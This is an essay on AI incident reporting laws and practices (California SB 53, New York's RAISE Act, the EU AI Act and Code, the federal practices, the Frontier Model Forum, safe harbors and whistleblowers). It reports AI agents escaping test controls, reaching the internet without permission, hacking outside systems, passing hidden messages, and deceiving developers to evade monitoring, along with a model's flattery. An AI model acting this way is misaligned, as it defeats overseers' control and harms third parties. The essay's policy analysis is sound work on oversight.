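Finding two reports of one event is also easier than finding two events with the same cause. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) uses "variant" for a new event that closely resembles an earlier incident in its causes, harms and technology. Variants would be especially useful to a developer, because they show which mistakes keep happening. But Russo and colleagues' software compares wording, and they acknowledge that it may overlook causes the text doesn't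 mention. If one company's agent deletes customer records and another's wipes a hospital's appointment system, the news reports may have few words in common. Someone, for now probably one of the two editors, would have to notice that both agents had been given a live password, which would be possible only if the reports mentioned it.

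## Reporting duties and sharing channels between labs

Governments can demand details that rarely reach the news. California and the European Union already require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from the start of 2027. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. Several of the largest AI companies have agreed to share some safety information privately.

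For a lesson to last under any of these arrangements, the company has to record why the failure happened, someone has to keep the record, and other developers have to see it. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, other labs needed to know about the software flaw, but also that an OpenAI team had seen similar behavior in May and that the leaders who responded in July didn't know about it.

### California, New York and Illinois

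California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result
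- a catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under the law, a risk is "catastrophic" only if a single event could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Nothing on that scale happened at Hugging Face and nobody was hurt, which rules out the first three. The fourth comes closer because the agents got past OpenAI's restrictions, but it applies only if they deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California officials said the breach didn't meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think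 tank GovAI.

Making more incidents reportable wouldn't necessarily preserve more lessons. The state asks only for the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. OpenAI could have given all of that without mentioning May. SB 53 requires a company that redacts its published safety documents to keep the full versions for five years, but it sets no retention period for the transcripts and staff messages that would explain an incident.

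Other developers won't see the reports either, because SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized yearly summary that combines their details. The first summary may contain very little because the threshold for reporting is so high.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act would have tied reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition. Matias and Zhang argue that the law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting, and they want the state to make reporting less burdensome. They also criticize the law for selecting which models to cover by training cost and computing power, because these are poor guides to what an agent can do once it has tools.

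| Law | Applies from | Deadline for a report | Would it cover the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, according to state officials |
| New York's RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, since it adopts California's definition |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Start of 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not, for the same reason |
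| EU AI Act | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | Disputed |

The shorter reporting deadlines in New York and Illinois will make little difference if few incidents qualify. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that no case of AI agents breaking out has clearly met the states' definition so far. It also found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such a case. The FRONTIER bill, described in the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, would introduce federal incident reporting and independent audits while overriding state law in three areas.

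### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so the requirement doesn't cover near misses.

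The Hugging Face breach arguably did none of these things. The European Commission's guidance says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. That guidance isn't binding, but OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, so the EU has at least been able to ask questions that California didn't ask.

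The EU's *Code of Practice*, which companies can voluntarily follow to show they comply with the Act, is much more specific about what to record. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta declined. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, and between two and 15 days to report other serious incidents. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

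The reports must cover the chain of events, its root causes, and related patterns the company has found while monitoring its models, such as data on near misses. This last requirement comes closer than anything in the state laws to making OpenAI report what its staff saw in May and June. It may not cover all of that, because monitoring data won't include observations that staff never wrote down.

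Signatories must keep the relevant information for at least five years. At the rate SignalFire estimated OpenAI's staff were leaving, about 63% of the people there during an incident would have left within that time. The records would still exist, but people could use them only if they knew about them.

But the file stays with the company and the AI Office. GovAI points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of lessons by developers across the industry. Anthropic learned about the breach from a public announcement that no reporting law required OpenAI to make.

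### The federal practices

US agencies define incidents more broadly. According to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards, in March 2026 that federal definitions of a cybersecurity incident didn't fit an authorized agent that causes harm. In a conventional breach, an outsider attacks a system, whereas OpenAI's agents belonged to the company and had permission to be on its network.

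In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices that deal with this problem. It uses the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for advanced AI. It defines a *control incident* as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator explicitly or implicitly set, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A *control near miss* is an event that falls short of a control incident but poses a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

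By these definitions, what the OpenAI team saw in May was at least a near miss, because some agents had already reached the internet without permission. The engineer's failed delete command would also qualify, because she had told the model to work on a copy.

Each company still has to decide which actions are "significant". The agencies ask companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and list a common scoring system as future work. Until a common system exists, two labs could give the same event very different scores, which would make their counts of serious incidents hard to compare.

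The definitions also leave out some important failures. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. GPT-4o's flattery wouldn't qualify, because no agent escaped its controls. The 133 million chats that Anthropic ran without its bioweapons filters wouldn't qualify either, because staff made that mistake. A company that archived only control incidents would lose the lessons from failures like these.

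*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes what the agencies want companies to do after an incident. Staff should preserve the evidence, reconstruct what the agents did and look for root causes. They should then write an after-action report, similar to a postmortem, and strengthen the controls before restarting. Logs should be hard to tamper with, which matters more than it would in a hospital because the agents under investigation may have had access to the records. OpenAI's agents, for example, had administrator access to the service that held their messages.

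Two of the practices fit the Hugging Face case particularly well. One is to verify containment before letting agents resume work. OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7, two days after opening an incident, and the agents were back on the internet by the next day. The other is to give outsiders a way to report problems. A moderator of the programming wiki DseWiki had noticed strange activity by June 2, more than a month before the breach.

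Outsiders notice many incidents that automated monitors miss. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. But the moderator could have used a reporting channel only if he had known who operated the agents. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which would help.

The practices include channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies, and the last is to share information publicly. All of them are voluntary, so a company can decide how long to keep its evidence and whether to tell anyone. The system is also still being developed, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting with more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and information sharing among the areas for future work.

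### The White House demand

After Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had filed 20 visa applications, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to remedy any harm. Days later, according to Hoefer, it assigned Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the War Department, to work out how companies should report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

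AI companies had given the White House reason to be impatient by reporting incidents slowly. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

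A drawback of fast reporting is that early explanations are often wrong. Anthropic took about six weeks to replace its first account of its July incidents with a better one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by the AI companies' industry group, warns governments against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. In Australia, OpenAI held back its preliminary findings until it had finished investigating, and later apologized for doing so.

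A government can avoid most of this conflict by asking for two reports. The first would tell affected people what happened, early enough for them to protect themselves, and the second would explain why it happened. The EU's Code already works this way. If Michael's process asks only for the first, officials will hear about many incidents quickly but learn little about how to prevent the next one.

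Sending reports to the War Department could also make companies less frank. The department buys AI systems, and a company might worry about losing a contract if it reports its mistakes openly. Pilots trust NASA with their mistakes partly because NASA has no power over their licenses. NIST doesn't regulate AI companies, so it would be a more natural place to send lessons, even if urgent warnings go to the military first.

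### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies can also warn each other without involving a government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Its member companies have signed an agreement to exchange three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as a method for getting a model to ignore its safety training
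- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or an advanced cyberattack.

Sharing through the Forum could have passed on part of the lesson from the Hugging Face breach. The software flaw might count as a vulnerability, and the agents' hacking skills were a capability of concern. But the Forum's categories don't obviously cover the fact that staff noticed something odd, had no clear duty to report it and let a test continue. Another company could receive every technical detail and still have the same weakness in how its staff report and respond to warning signs.

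Outsiders can't check how well the exchange works. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear. The Forum may have prevented several incidents, or its members may hardly use the agreement. A yearly count of warnings sent, and of how many led a member to change something, would help settle this without exposing secrets.

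The agreement also covers only the developers that signed it. It leaves out firms that build evaluations, such as Irregular, which can carry the same mistake into several labs, and government testers, who run the same models. Both groups benefit more from public reports. OpenAI said in September that it would start publishing such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anyone can read these reports, but OpenAI will leave out details that it might have given to a small group under a confidentiality agreement.

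GovAI wants to make reporting near misses compulsory, and to include what happens in training, evaluation and internal use. But the Frontier Model Forum (2026) considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses and other early signs of trouble. It also warns against rules under which sharing information could accidentally trigger a duty to report. A company might not tell a competitor about a near miss if doing so meant it also had to notify a regulator.

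The Forum's members have an interest in the answer because they would have to file the reports, but their concern about volume has some basis. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. However, at its June 2026 rate, NASA's aviation reporting system receives 30,000 reports in about two and a half months. AI transcripts take longer to read than pilots' accounts, but a regulator could require full reports only for near misses above a certain severity and counts of the rest.

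A bigger problem with voluntary sharing is that companies choose what to share. Aviation's reporting system is voluntary too, but pilots who use it can avoid a penalty. An AI company that admits a near miss gets no comparable benefit.

### Should the law protect a frank report?

A *safe harbor* would give companies a reason to be open by sparing them some of the legal consequences of what they report. GovAI proposes that governments pilot one. Hoefer points out that without this protection, a report explaining what failed and what engineers knew at the time can be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another lab.

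OpenAI's two August accounts of the early signals illustrate the difficulty. Another lab learns about as much from reading that the signals "could have" led to a faster response as from reading that they "should have". But "should have" is a much more damaging admission in a negligence suit, where a court has to decide what a reasonable company would have done.

The case against protection is that it could reward companies that knowingly take risks. Suppose managers know that agents are getting out of a test environment but let the test run because they have a deadline to meet. If they could report the resulting breach and escape liability, they would have less reason to stop the next test. The people harmed might also never learn that the managers knew, a fact that could decide whether they win compensation.

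Companies may also need less protection than they think. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorized access, a standard that is hard to apply when an AI agent acts by itself. They conclude that companies mostly bear no responsibility when agents break out and hack. If that's right, fear of liability can't fully explain companies' silence, and removing liability won't end it. However, a negligence claim doesn't require intent, and a company's lawyers will worry about cases that nobody has brought yet.

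A narrow safe harbor avoids some of these problems. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, proposes protecting companies that take part and penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. A law could also protect the discussion of an incident but not the underlying facts, as medical privilege does. Victims could then obtain the transcripts and alerts, but not the review in which engineers debated what they should have done.

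That line is harder to draw for an AI company than for a surgeon. The most important finding about the Hugging Face breach was that some staff had seen the warning signs. A victim should be able to get this finding because it is a fact about the company's conduct, but the company would also most like to protect it. A safe harbor covering such findings would hide too much, but without that protection people may not write them down.

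Near misses are the best place to start protecting reports from being used as evidence, because nobody has been harmed and so nobody needs the evidence yet. But the protection could hurt a later victim. The engineer's company might report her near miss but not fix the script. If the script let another model delete the same database a year later, the customer would want to use the report to prove that the company had known about the problem. A sensible rule would therefore end the protection if the company didn't fix the problem by an agreed date.

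GovAI's last recommendation would support such a rule. Developers would have to plan how to fix failures, someone would check that they had carried out the plans, and the lessons would go to the rest of the industry. Checking matters because organizations are poor judges of their own follow-up. Every English hospital said it was following the rules on spinal injections when only half were. GovAI also wants governments to specify which data developers must preserve, since nobody can check a fix against an incident whose transcripts have been deleted.

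The body that receives protected reports probably shouldn't also punish companies. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* compares nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals, and finds that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability. The two goals call for opposite designs, so a government that wants both may need two systems. CSET, the Georgetown research center, has proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting, with an independent board to investigate significant incidents.

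GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. If AI had a board like the one that investigates American air accidents, the public wouldn't have to depend on what OpenAI let METR see in six days. An investigator with legal powers could have asked for the staff messages from May and the reasoning behind the decision to continue on June 27.

### Employees who report

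When a company hides an incident, an employee may be the only person able to reveal it. SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In the EU, whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

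These protections cover serious wrongdoing, but most lessons don't start with serious wrongdoing. In May, a few agents leaving each other messages would probably not have looked like a specific danger of mass casualties. SB 53 also doesn't list other labs or outside evaluators among those an employee may tell, so a researcher who wants to warn a competitor about a near miss still needs the company's permission.
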